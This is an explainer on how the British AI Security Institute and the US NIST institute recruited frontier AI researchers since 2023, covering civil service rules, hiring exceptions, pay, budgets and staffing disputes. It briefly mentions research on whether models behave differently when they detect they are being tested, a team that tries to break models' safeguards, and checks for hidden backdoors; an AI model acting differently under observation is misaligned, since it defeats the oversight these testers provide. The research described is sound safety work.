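# Civilian government hiring of frontier AI experts since 2023

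## Who are governments trying to hire, and into what?

Since 2023 the British and American governments have tried to recruit machine-learning researchers into civilian public service. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn from data rather than follow rules written by a programmer, and it is used to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The governments have mainly wanted people who understand frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many of these people work for frontier labs, the companies that train those models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Although the labs pay far more than a ministry can, officials have recruited from them, as well as from universities and non-profits, largely to test new models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

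### The work and the people who can do it

Governments are mainly trying to hire research scientists and research engineers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models from inside a ministry, has advertised both jobs. *Research Scientist, AISI* describes a scientist who frames research questions and hypotheses, invents methods, designs experiments on frontier models and publishes the results. *Research Engineer, AISI* describes an engineer who builds and maintains the systems those experiments run on, including evaluation pipelines, the software that gives a model test tasks and scores its answers.

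Suppose a research scientist and a research engineer want to know whether a model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. The scientist has to design a comparison that would show the difference, perhaps using the same task in an obvious and a disguised form, and rule out more mundane explanations for the results. The engineer has to run that comparison thousands of times on several models, in a way a colleague could repeat. A team at the AI Security Institute works on this problem, and its mid-2026 advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, was open to candidates anywhere between the two roles. The team's scientists must be able to write research code. Both scientists and engineers must also be able to direct AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and check what the agents produce.

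Few people have done this work on the largest models. The same advert listed work with models of about 100 billion parameters or more (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts) as useful experience for engineers. A doctoral student can modify a small public model on a university's computers, but learning how a frontier training run behaves, and how it goes wrong, generally takes a job at one of the handful of companies that do them. Testing is somewhat easier to learn outside these companies because a few non-profits do it, though they are small.

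The British government found few frontier AI experts when it started looking. In a progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a forerunner of the institute, called its recruits "some of the hardest people to hire in the world". In June 2023, its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had only one frontier AI researcher among roughly 1,500 civil servants. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years of experience in the field and had paused a PhD that April to join.

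Governments also hire many people for AI work who are not frontier researchers, and public totals often combine the two groups. Data scientists and software engineers apply existing tools, for example to build a model that flags doubtful benefit claims or to repair the database behind a public website. Departments need far more of them than of frontier researchers, and can find them more easily because banks, retailers and consultancies train them in large numbers. Policy staff write strategies, draft rules, negotiate with companies and foreign governments, and turn test results into advice for ministers. They have to understand what a model can do, but are not expected to build or probe one.

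Job titles are a poor guide to these differences. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, but its research unit includes software engineers and delivery staff as well as scientists. The institute has also advertised for a "workplace technology engineer" to work on its own internal systems. Experience at a frontier lab is not a reliable guide either. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Rajkumar was a researcher by training, yet the Taskforce credited him with shaping policy.

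A government can therefore announce a large number of "AI hires" without gaining anyone able to test a frontier model. The Taskforce instead reported its researchers' collective experience at the frontier, which it put at over 50 years by September 2023, compared with Rajkumar's three. This total excludes generalists but doesn't show how many researchers there were, since ten people with five years each would reach 50 years, as would 25 people with two.

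### Why governments want their own testers

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak (2023), then prime minister, argued that the state should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", a phrase the Taskforce had used seven weeks earlier. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that competition gave them reasons to build the best models fastest. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also said testing should come before regulation, since Parliament could hardly write sensible laws for a technology that nobody yet fully understood.

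Most of this is an argument for independent testing, which a government could pay outsiders to do. The Taskforce brought in several, among them ARC Evals, a non-profit that had examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. The national-security point is a stronger reason for a government to employ its own experts, because a tester may need to know state secrets to judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen is dangerous. A ministry also needs experts to tell whether a contractor's tests are any good. The Taskforce quoted a remark about AI that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had made in May 2023, that "there's no one in the government who could get it right", and said this was what it meant to change.

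When Sunak's government launched its institute, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed it. Amodei called government capacity to measure models critical to managing their risks. The companies' support mattered because the Taskforce had no legal power to demand access to unreleased models and relied on their promises to provide it.

### Two institutes and a hiring drive

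The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation within the science ministry, not a regulator. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. That November, the UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the taskforce would become an institute on "a permanent footing". The institute's staff test leading models before and after release, advise officials in Britain and allied countries, and do their own research on making models safer. The institute gives its budget as £66 million a year and has priority use of public supercomputers.

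The US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Commerce Department. It was set up in the same month as the British one, and the two shared the name AI Safety Institute for more than a year. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors. The institute has changed its name twice under Donald Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). It still had that name in July 2026, when *Chris Fall Steps Down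 as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported its director's resignation. Its present name includes "Super Intelligence", the term Trump ordered agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" on 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

President Joe Biden ordered the talent surge, a hiring drive, on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, which covered AI safety and the government's own use of AI. The order told federal agencies to recruit both AI specialists and "AI-enabling" staff, a category broad enough to include data scientists, product managers and policy analysts. The surge had no laboratory of its own, and recruits joined existing agencies, often to work on ordinary public services. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

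| Body | Name | From | Head of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 | Sunak |
| | Frontier AI Taskforce | 7 September 2023 | Sunak |
| | AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 | Sunak; Keir Starmer from July 2024 |
| | AI Security Institute | February 2025 | Starmer; Andy Burnham from 2026 |
| US institute | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Biden; Trump from January 2025 |
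| | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | Trump |
| | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Second half of 2026 | Trump |
| Talent surge | Ordered by Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 (revoked 20 January 2025) | Biden |

### How Britain appoints civil servants

The Taskforce called itself a start-up inside government, but said it followed the same rules as the rest of government. The main rule for hiring is in *Part 1 The civil service* of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, which requires selection "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, interprets this requirement in its *Recruitment Principles 2018*, which departments must follow. The aim is to appoint the person best suited to the job and keep bias out of the choice, according to the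 Institute for Government's *Civil service recruitment*.

A department advertises the post, publishes its selection criteria, uses them to sift the applications and interviews those who pass. A minister cannot simply offer a brilliant researcher a permanent job. The successful candidate normally receives a permanent post at a fixed grade, and newcomers usually start at the bottom of that grade's pay band. Most civil servants stay in post when the government changes.

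The UK institute hires within this system but makes exceptions for technical staff. It pays them a talent allowance on top of the civil service base salary and keeps their posts outside the pay framework that covers the government's other digital specialists. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, candidates for technical roles sit one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and two to four interviews. Policy and operations staff must meet the usual civil service nationality requirements, according to the same page, but the institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. However, its two general adverts for scientists and engineers ruled out visa sponsorship.

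The law also allows exceptions to open competition. One is for special advisers, the political aides whom ministers choose themselves. Others are time-limited and come under the Civil Service Commission's own principles. The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as the example of a field in which the civil service "simply struggles to recruit". Such appointments are usually short, and *Exceptions* mentions secondments (loans of staff from another employer) as typical. Departments can approve most of these appointments themselves, but they need the Commission's consent from the second-lowest pay band of the senior civil service upwards, and in some cases below it.

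### How the United States appoints federal employees

American federal hiring has two main tracks. Most civilian jobs have traditionally belonged to the competitive service, where the rules follow similar principles to the British ones but are more mechanical. An agency announces the vacancy, rates the applicants, sorts them by rating and gives preference to eligible military veterans. Most white-collar jobs are graded on the General Schedule, a national pay scale with 15 grades. The hiring process is slow and has often relied on applicants' ratings of their own skills, which are a poor way to distinguish machine learning experts from people with only a basic knowledge of the field.

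The excepted service covers posts that Congress, the president or the government's personnel office has exempted from that procedure. Agencies filling these posts have more freedom to set requirements and choose whom to hire. The excepted service includes lawyers, many fellows and some political appointees who leave with the president.

Direct-hire authority can remove much of the delay in hiring people with scarce technical skills into the competitive service, but it doesn't change the salary. When the Office of Personnel Management finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need, it can let an agency appoint any qualified applicant without rating, ranking or veterans' preference. The agency must still give public notice of the job.

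Whichever track an agency uses, it can offer a permanent job or a term appointment, which ends on a fixed date, commonly after one to four years. Some people who work at an agency are not its employees. Besides federal hiring, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* gave experts two other examples of ways to take part, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits, neither of which puts a person on the federal payroll.

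New employees also serve a probationary period, usually one year in the competitive service, and many people in the excepted service serve a similar trial period of up to two years. During this period, an agency can dismiss them quickly and they have little recourse. Afterward, an agency that wants to dismiss someone for poor work or misconduct has to give notice, hear a reply and be ready to defend its decision on appeal. A researcher who joined in March 2024 with a one-year probation or a two-year trial period would still have been serving it when Trump took office in January 2025.

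## How did Britain build a research team inside a ministry?

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, not as a research team. Sunak's government announced the taskforce on 24 April 2023 with £100 million. Its main aims were "sovereign" British AI capability and wide adoption across the economy, though safety was also part of the plan. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the money would go into infrastructure for AI models and into buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months.

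Safety research had become the priority by 18 June, when the government named Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual survey of AI since 2018. Ministers asked him to focus on research before the global AI safety summit that Britain would host later that year, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Sunak, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the three lab leaders.

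The new priority changed whom the Taskforce had to hire. To test unreleased models, it needed people who had worked on similar ones, and the ministry had only Rajkumar. Buying AI for hospitals would instead have required procurement officials, and engineers who could fit a model into an existing service.

Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government also promised the Taskforce the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. The Frontier AI Taskforce acknowledged that this authority had limits, since the ministry's most senior official still answered for the money and the Treasury's usual spending controls applied. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, became the Taskforce's director to help Hogarth work within these rules.

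### From one researcher to more than 100

Hogarth (2024) recalled in the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that he and Rajkumar started recruiting in July 2023. By 7 September, 11 weeks into its work, the Taskforce had researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft, two AI safety non-profits and a university research centre. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, had also signed up to be research director while keeping his university post. The Taskforce put the team's collective experience at more than 50 years.

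Seven weeks later, the figure had risen to 150 years. Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a machine learning ethics team at Twitter, had joined to work on social harms. Even so, the Frontier AI Taskforce said its "hardest challenge" so far was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Growth then slowed, and the total reached 168 years in January 2024, by which time the Taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute.

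| Date | Collective frontier experience | Technical team |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 researcher |
| September 2023 | Over 50 years | Not given |
| October 2023 | 150 years | Not given |
| January–February 2024 | 168 years | 23 researchers |
| May 2024 | Not given | Over 30 researchers |
| Mid-2026 | Not given | Over 100 technical staff |

In February 2024, Hogarth set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the team at over 30 in May, so it had been adding roughly two people a month. At that pace it would have had about 45 by December, so it had to recruit nearly 50% faster to reach even the bottom of the target range. These counts don't show whether it met the target on time, but by 2026 the institute had well exceeded it.

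The later figure may not count quite the same people, because the early reports counted "technical researchers" while the AI Security Institute now counts "technical staff", a broader term. The whole organisation is much larger, with around 250 people according to a spring 2026 job advert for its *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, but that was probably a count of the technical staff alone.

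The institute has outlasted the ministry that created it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government had scrapped by August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

### Measuring a team in years of experience

The Taskforce said it would hold itself accountable by tracking its researchers' total years of frontier experience, which Hogarth later called its "core KPI" (key performance indicator). When the total rose from 50 to 150 years, the Taskforce reported that it had tripled the capacity of its research team. But two teams with the same total experience can differ in capacity.

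| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 4 | 16 |
| Frontier experience each | 12 years | 3 years |
| Days worked per week | 1 | 5 |
| Total experience | 48 years | 48 years |
| Researcher-days per week | 4 | 80 |

Both teams have the same score, but Team B can do 20 times as much work, so the score is nearly useless for estimating how many models a team could test before a summit. A government can raise its score by signing up veterans, even for a day a week, but gains little by hiring a talented person who has just finished a PhD. Still, a few experienced people may be the right place to start in a ministry with almost no expertise. Team A might be better at deciding which tests are worth running, and its members' reputations might attract the next 16 people.

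The total can also rise without any hiring, because a team of 23 gains 23 years of experience every year. If the institute counted that time, it accounts for about four to six of the 18 years added between November and January. The total also doesn't show turnover, since it rose over the winter even though Chowdhury and another early recruit stepped back.

None of the progress reports defines a year of frontier experience. If the 168 years belonged to the 23 researchers Hogarth counted in early February, they averaged just over seven years each. Geoffrey Irving, whom Hogarth then introduced as one of the world's leading AI safety researchers, had worked in machine learning for eight years. The typical recruit is unlikely to have worked on the most advanced models for almost as long, so the institute probably counted a good deal of academic or general machine learning research, or included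 people outside the 23.

By May 2024, Hogarth was reporting only the number of researchers. A headcount gives a newcomer the same weight as someone with Irving's experience, but it is harder to inflate and easier to compare with a target.

### What the institute offered besides money

In October 2023, the Taskforce wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." It also recognised that researchers stayed at the labs for prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field, as well as for pay. A sense of public duty would not make up for all of that, so the Taskforce also tried to make the job itself attractive to researchers.

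Britain began by seeking access to companies' models. In June 2023, several large AI companies promised to let the Taskforce examine their models earlier and in more depth than outsiders normally could. The Taskforce was still working with them to arrange this at the end of October, so the first recruits joined partly because of access that had only been promised. What is now the AI Security Institute had started testing models before release by February 2024, and its 2026 job adverts offer staff pre-release access to several companies' models. It also has access to reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, from more than one lab. A researcher at OpenAI, by contrast, can study OpenAI's unreleased models in depth but usually not Anthropic's.

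This access has become more valuable as the companies have grown more cautious about releasing their models. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. The New York Times reported that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. But the institute's researchers still do not learn how the companies train their best models, so someone who wants to understand training has a good reason to stay at a lab. The access is also a fragile basis for recruitment because it depends on the goodwill of the companies the institute is trying to hire from.

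Researchers also need computing power, which universities and governments have generally lacked. The Taskforce wanted to give its staff the same resources for safety work as they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. It first relied on the data science team in Downing Street for computing infrastructure. It then helped the ministry and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised AI chips. The Taskforce expected this to allow larger experiments, such as studies of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

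Well-known researchers helped give the team prestige. In July 2023, one potential recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might find some good people but doubted they would ever get someone like Irving. Irving joined from Google DeepMind as a research director in February 2024. Hogarth used the announcement to invite applications from researchers who wanted to work with Irving, Leung, Gal and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, he also found that researchers there had been privately urging people they knew to join. The appeal of working with particular people lasts only while they stay, and the institute's careers page now lists both Irving and Gal as former leaders.

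The institute could also offer a position inside the government, which no company could. It advertises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, and Leung has served as both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer. A researcher who finds that a model can help with a cyberattack can expect the result to reach officials who can act on it. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer*, an advert from June 2026, also offers the freedom to publish and to pursue research without pressure to ship a product.

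These attractions have drawn some people who had excellent alternatives. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard-educated American, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco and leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards. In May 2024, the institute announced a San Francisco office for people who preferred to stay in California.

### Hiring without an open competition

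A slow hiring process can lose even willing candidates. In October 2023, the Taskforce was collecting expressions of interest through an online form and advertising engineering jobs on LinkedIn. By January 2024, the AI Safety Institute was sending applicants for its technical posts to Civil Service Jobs, the government's recruitment site. The people it wanted worked in a field where hiring was much faster, usually taking one week from application to starting work, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

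An open competition can hardly move that fast. The Civil Service Commission requires a panel of at least two people to rank the candidates fit for the job, and the department must offer the post to the top-ranked candidate. The department must also treat candidates alike before the decision. If one shortlisted researcher has coffee with Irving to learn about the job, the others must have the same chance.

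Three of the exceptions to open competition suit the institute:

- Exception 1 covers temporary appointments, where the need is too urgent or the job too short for a full competition.
- Exception 3 covers secondments from outside the civil service.
- Exception 4 covers highly specialist skills that are not readily available in the civil service, where a competition is unlikely to find someone in time.

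Each normally allows an appointment of up to two years. The Commission must approve senior appointments in advance, as well as the appointment of anyone paid at least a director's minimum salary (£88,000 in 2018), whatever their grade. The rule makes sense for managers, but it also covers highly paid research engineers who manage nobody. The institute would have had to seek the Commission's approval for each of these engineers separately.

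In 2024 the institute asked the Civil Service Commission for help, and together they piloted "class approvals". The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) explains how these work. The Commission approves a type of appointment before the department knows whom it will appoint, and sets conditions. The department can then make several appointments of that type without asking permission each time, but has to report each one. For the institute, the conditions covered the kinds of job and how it chose people, including technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission was satisfied enough with the pilot to expand it and offer the same arrangement to other organisations.

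The Commission listed 15 of the institute's appointments under this system between April and October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment (the study of how to make models behave as intended), several software and research engineers, and a chief information security officer. All 15 joined for 24 months under Exception 1, which covers temporary appointments, although the ministry had justified the arrangement partly by saying the skills were rare. The number may be higher, because the list leaves out people below the director's salary threshold and anyone whose name the government keeps confidential.

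The jobs are temporary, which is a drawback for recruits. Extending an appointment beyond two years requires the Commission's approval, and departments can use the exception for making temporary staff permanent only in junior grades. A research engineer who wants a permanent post would normally have to win an open competition. The first people on the 2025 list will reach the two-year limit in about spring 2027, and by then the institute will have to recruit some of its own staff again.

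The Commission did not say how much time class approvals have saved, and as the regulator it was describing its own success. Leung agreed, however, that the new process had allowed the institute to compete for specialists.

### How candidates got through in 2026

The institute has its own recruiters, who look for people at frontier labs and start-ups who "would not normally be available to government". They build contacts at conferences and try to "close" candidates, as a company would.

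Its mid-2026 advert for the team that studies whether models can detect testing gave six stages, though some candidates would skip a few:

1. A review of the application and CV
2. A screening call
3. A technical assessment
4. A research interview
5. A behavioural interview
6. A final interview with senior leaders

Much of this process tests for qualities that a CV doesn't show well. The institute wanted research scientists who could find flaws in other people's safety claims and had "good research taste", meaning the ability to choose promising questions and abandon dead ends. The behavioural interview, in which candidates describe how they acted in past jobs, is closer to ordinary civil service practice. But the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* tells applicants for policy and operations posts that they need not follow the rigid answer formats common elsewhere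 in government.

The AI Security Institute also recruits through more conventional campaigns. In April 2026, it advertised for research engineers at three levels of seniority in a single open competition. Recruiters would sift CVs and personal statements, then interview the best applicants about their experience and technical skills. Candidates who narrowly missed the standard could still receive an offer at a lower grade.

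The choice of hiring route matters most to foreigners. The April campaign followed the usual civil service nationality rules, which admit British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and many Europeans and some Turkish nationals with established rights there. Americans were eligible only if they qualified in some other way, such as through a European family member, and the campaign offered no visas. The June adverts followed the institute's wider rule for technical posts and invited applicants of any nationality.

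This wider rule matters a lot because most frontier labs are American. Under the usual list, Davies could not have joined as an American without some other qualifying status. An American engineer who saw only the April advert might reasonably have concluded that they could not apply.

### What still gets in the way

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that recruiting remained a challenge and that pay was well below what AI companies offer. People who have worked at the institute also describe obstacles that higher pay would not remove. Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser there, listed several in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

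Wallich said that two civil service practices meant to make hiring fair, name-blind recruitment and standardised panel assessments, can make specialist technical talent harder to spot. Name-blind recruitment hides applicants' names from assessors to reduce bias. But in a small field, assessors who know a researcher's name can easily find their papers and code, which are often the best evidence of what they can do. The field's size also causes a problem for panels that do know the names, because members must declare any prior knowledge of an applicant, and an expert in frontier AI is likely to have met many of the serious candidates.

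Wallich also complains that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff and that slow security clearance can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions. The delays undercut the wider nationality rule, because the institute can hire a foreign researcher who then cannot share their knowledge where it may be needed most.

This account comes from one former employee, Wallich, who now works at a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, but the institute's job adverts support part of it. According to one advert, the head of operations must be comfortable "navigating Treasury processes and central HR frameworks" in the morning and discussing AI models with engineers in the afternoon. Wallich credited class approvals with speeding up hiring, but they don't help engineers already in post who are waiting for a promotion or a clearance.

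## How was the US AI Safety Institute staffed before 2025?

Unlike the British institute, the US institute had a parent agency with many scientists. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in November 2023 as part of NIST, which had about 3,400 employees and a similar number of guest researchers, students and postdoctoral researchers (Basu, 2024, *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*). But few of them specialised in AI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) listed only 28 existing posts for AI research, standards and testing. The institute therefore had to recruit most of its experts from elsewhere, and did so more slowly than the British institute.

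### Why a measurement agency

NIST has been the country's measurement laboratory since 1901. It keeps the standards behind units such as the kilogram and helps industries agree on how to test their products. It has also tested software for decades, including speech and facial recognition systems. In January 2023, nine months before Biden's executive order, it published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

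Testing a frontier model is partly a measurement problem. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to define what counts as help, design tasks that detect it, and show that another laboratory would get the same result. NIST's scientists knew how to do this kind of work, but not on frontier models.

NIST is also not a regulator, which made it less threatening to companies when the institute had to ask for access to their models. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, told Basu that the agency had worked with companies for decades and had a "pretty seamless relationship" with them.

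In VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*, Rumman Chowdhury, who had worked for the British Taskforce, called NIST "the adults in the room" on AI standards. She pointed out that its staff were federal employees rather than political appointees, so they did not depend on whoever was in power. This was true of established staff, but new recruits would first have to complete a probationary period.

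### What recruits found there

NIST could offer researchers a distinguished place to work. Five scientists have won Nobel prizes for research they did there. One of them, the physicist Bill Phillips, told Basu that NIST's style of research was between a university's and a company's, and that its managers were happy to wait a long time for results. But NIST was famous for atomic clocks and laser cooling, not language models, so its reputation probably mattered less to researchers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind than to physicists.

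NIST also uses its own pay bands instead of the General Schedule's grades, which gives its managers more room to set salaries. It got its other hiring powers late. In June 2024, seven months after Harris's announcement, Locascio told NIST's advisory committee that the agency had received flexible hiring authorities and was beginning to use them, according to NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, June 11, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024). NIST had already asked Congress to expand them.

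The institute was constrained more by a lack of money than by a lack of legal flexibility in hiring. In March 2024, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to set up the institute, but Congress did not add this to the agency's budget. NIST had to take the money from its existing research funds, in a year when Congress had cut its main laboratory account by $33 million. Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024) reports that Locascio told a House committee in May that the cuts had led to a hiring freeze and that NIST had let go of students and postdoctoral researchers working on electric vehicles and on clinical and biological standards.

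The institute was thus competing with the laboratories around it, some of which were badly understaffed. At the June meeting, NIST's chief metrologist, James Olthoff, said that 60% of its calibration staff were eligible to retire and that customers were waiting twice as long for calibrations as they had five years earlier. *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (Taylor, 2024) reported that Frank Lucas, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, praised NIST's AI work but worried that its new duties would distract it from its core programmes.

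Buildings making up nearly 78% of the floor area at NIST's main campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, were in poor to critical condition. The Washington Post described black mould, leaks, blackouts and unreliable internet connections, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. This probably did little direct harm to the institute's recruitment, because its staff had offices in Washington and San Francisco and AI researchers don't need the tightly controlled temperature and humidity that a physics experiment may require. The greater harm was to the budget, since NIST had about $1.1 billion of overdue maintenance and was asking Congress to fund repairs and AI staff at the same time.

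### The first leaders

The institute got its first two leaders in February 2024, neither of whom came from a frontier lab. Elizabeth Kelly, who became director, had been a special assistant to President Biden for economic policy. In a Commerce Department statement, Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, called her "a driving force" behind the AI executive order. Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, became chief technology officer.

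Long-serving NIST employees did much of the early work. One led the creation of the institute's consortium of outside organisations, which advised on testing and standards, and another kept the agency to the executive order's deadlines, according to NIST's *Minutes of the Wednesday, February 14, 2024 Webinar Meeting* (2024). Most of those deadlines fell within 270 days of the order, so NIST had to produce guidance on several subjects while it was still building the institute.

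In April, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named five more leaders. Paul Christiano would head the work on AI safety, and Mark Latonero the institute's dealings with other countries. Adam Russell became chief vision officer, Rob Reich a senior adviser, and Mara Campbell both chief of staff and acting chief operating officer (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

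Christiano was the frontier researcher among them. At OpenAI, he had helped develop the technique of training language models on human judgements of their answers, which companies later used to make chatbots. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, one of the groups the British Taskforce had brought in to test models.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

News that Christiano would be appointed had leaked a month earlier. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported, based on at least two anonymous sources, that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the appointment.

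Staff reportedly objected to Christiano partly because they feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism gives priority to humanity's long-term future. Many people in these circles worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. Critics of effective altruism argue that its concern with future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that researchers can already measure, such as bias and misinformation.

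Some of the anger was about how the Commerce Department had chosen Christiano. One source said the department had rushed him through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day, and the choice reportedly came directly from Raimondo. In December, House Science Committee members from both parties had already criticised NIST for planning research grants linked to the institute without announcing a competition. One possible recipient was the RAND Corporation, a think tank that also had links to effective altruism.

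Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, defended Christiano's appointment. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" to examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, work the executive order had assigned to NIST. He also argued that a quick hire was something to celebrate, since it was necessary to meet the order's deadlines.

Yet Kaushik sympathised with the scientists. NIST was used to carefully measuring things that already existed, while the institute would evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. Kaushik said Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists.

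VentureBeat published its story before Raimondo, Kelly or Christiano had replied to its questions. Raimondo responded for the government in April by going ahead with the appointment and saying that the new leaders were the best in their fields, which defended Christiano's competence but did not address the complaint about process. The press coverage also exaggerated Christiano's authority. Slashdot ran the headline *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, although running the institute was Kelly's job. The text under the headline did quote a report that called VentureBeat's story "controversial".

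The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat said its sources had direct knowledge of the situation, but not that they worked at NIST. It did not say how many people objected or name anyone who had resigned. It is more plausible that some scientists were unhappy, since their own budget had been cut and an outsider with a different idea of what to measure was joining at a senior level. The British ministry ran less risk of such a quarrel because it had almost no AI researchers of its own.

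### How many people worked there?

There is no official public count of the institute's total or technical staff at the end of 2024. NIST's budget documents combine the institute with the agency's other AI work. NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, October 29, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024) describe the institute as expanding but give no headcount.

The advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025) noted that the law let NIST spend up to $10 million a year on setting up and running the institute. NIST's request for more AI staff implied a cost of about $170,000 a year for each new employee, including benefits. At that rate, $10 million would pay for just under 60 people if the institute bought no computing power and paid no contractors, which gives a rough upper limit on its staff.

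NIST requested an extra $47.7 million for AI in fiscal year 2025, planning to spend more than half on research contracts and grants and to fund the equivalent of 33 full-time employees in the first year. At that ratio, $10 million would pay for only about seven employees. The institute already had seven named leaders by April, so it must have spent a larger share on staff or borrowed some of them. A total staff of a few dozen is plausible, but this is an inference from the budget rather than a count.

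The slides in Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), which include Kelly's presentation to the advisory committee in June, describe the institute's team as coming from frontier labs, universities and government. They don't give the number from each.

Most of the staff seem to have been federal employees in new jobs. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that most were still on probation, and Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) said "virtually all" were. But people who had moved from another federal agency could also be on probation, so these reports don't show how many were new to government.

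There is also no public count of detailees, who are employees on loan from other agencies, or of outside researchers. NIST often mixes employees and outsiders in one team. Tabassi's slides list a project team in the AI Innovation Lab, a separate part of NIST, with eight federal employees and four other people, including Chowdhury as an associate. The institute may have mixed its teams in a similar way. It could also consult many more people from the consortium's 280 or so member organisations, but they were not its staff.

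### Why it grew more slowly than the British institute

Timing explains some of the gap. The British had begun recruiting four months before Harris announced the American institute, and had 23 technical researchers by the time Kelly became director. But the head start does not explain all of it, because the Americans took about three months to name a director, longer than the British had needed to bring in their first researchers from industry.

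After that, the main obstacle was probably a lack of money. NIST's budget request for fiscal year 2025 would have added 44 AI posts across the agency, including 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists and 10 social scientists. Congress did not provide the increase before the end of 2024, and House Republicans had proposed cutting NIST's budget by a further 6%. In May, Locascio had warned that it would be "very, very tough" to continue without more money for the institute. Agency heads have an incentive to say this when asking for funds, but the hiring freeze and the transfer from the laboratories support the claim.

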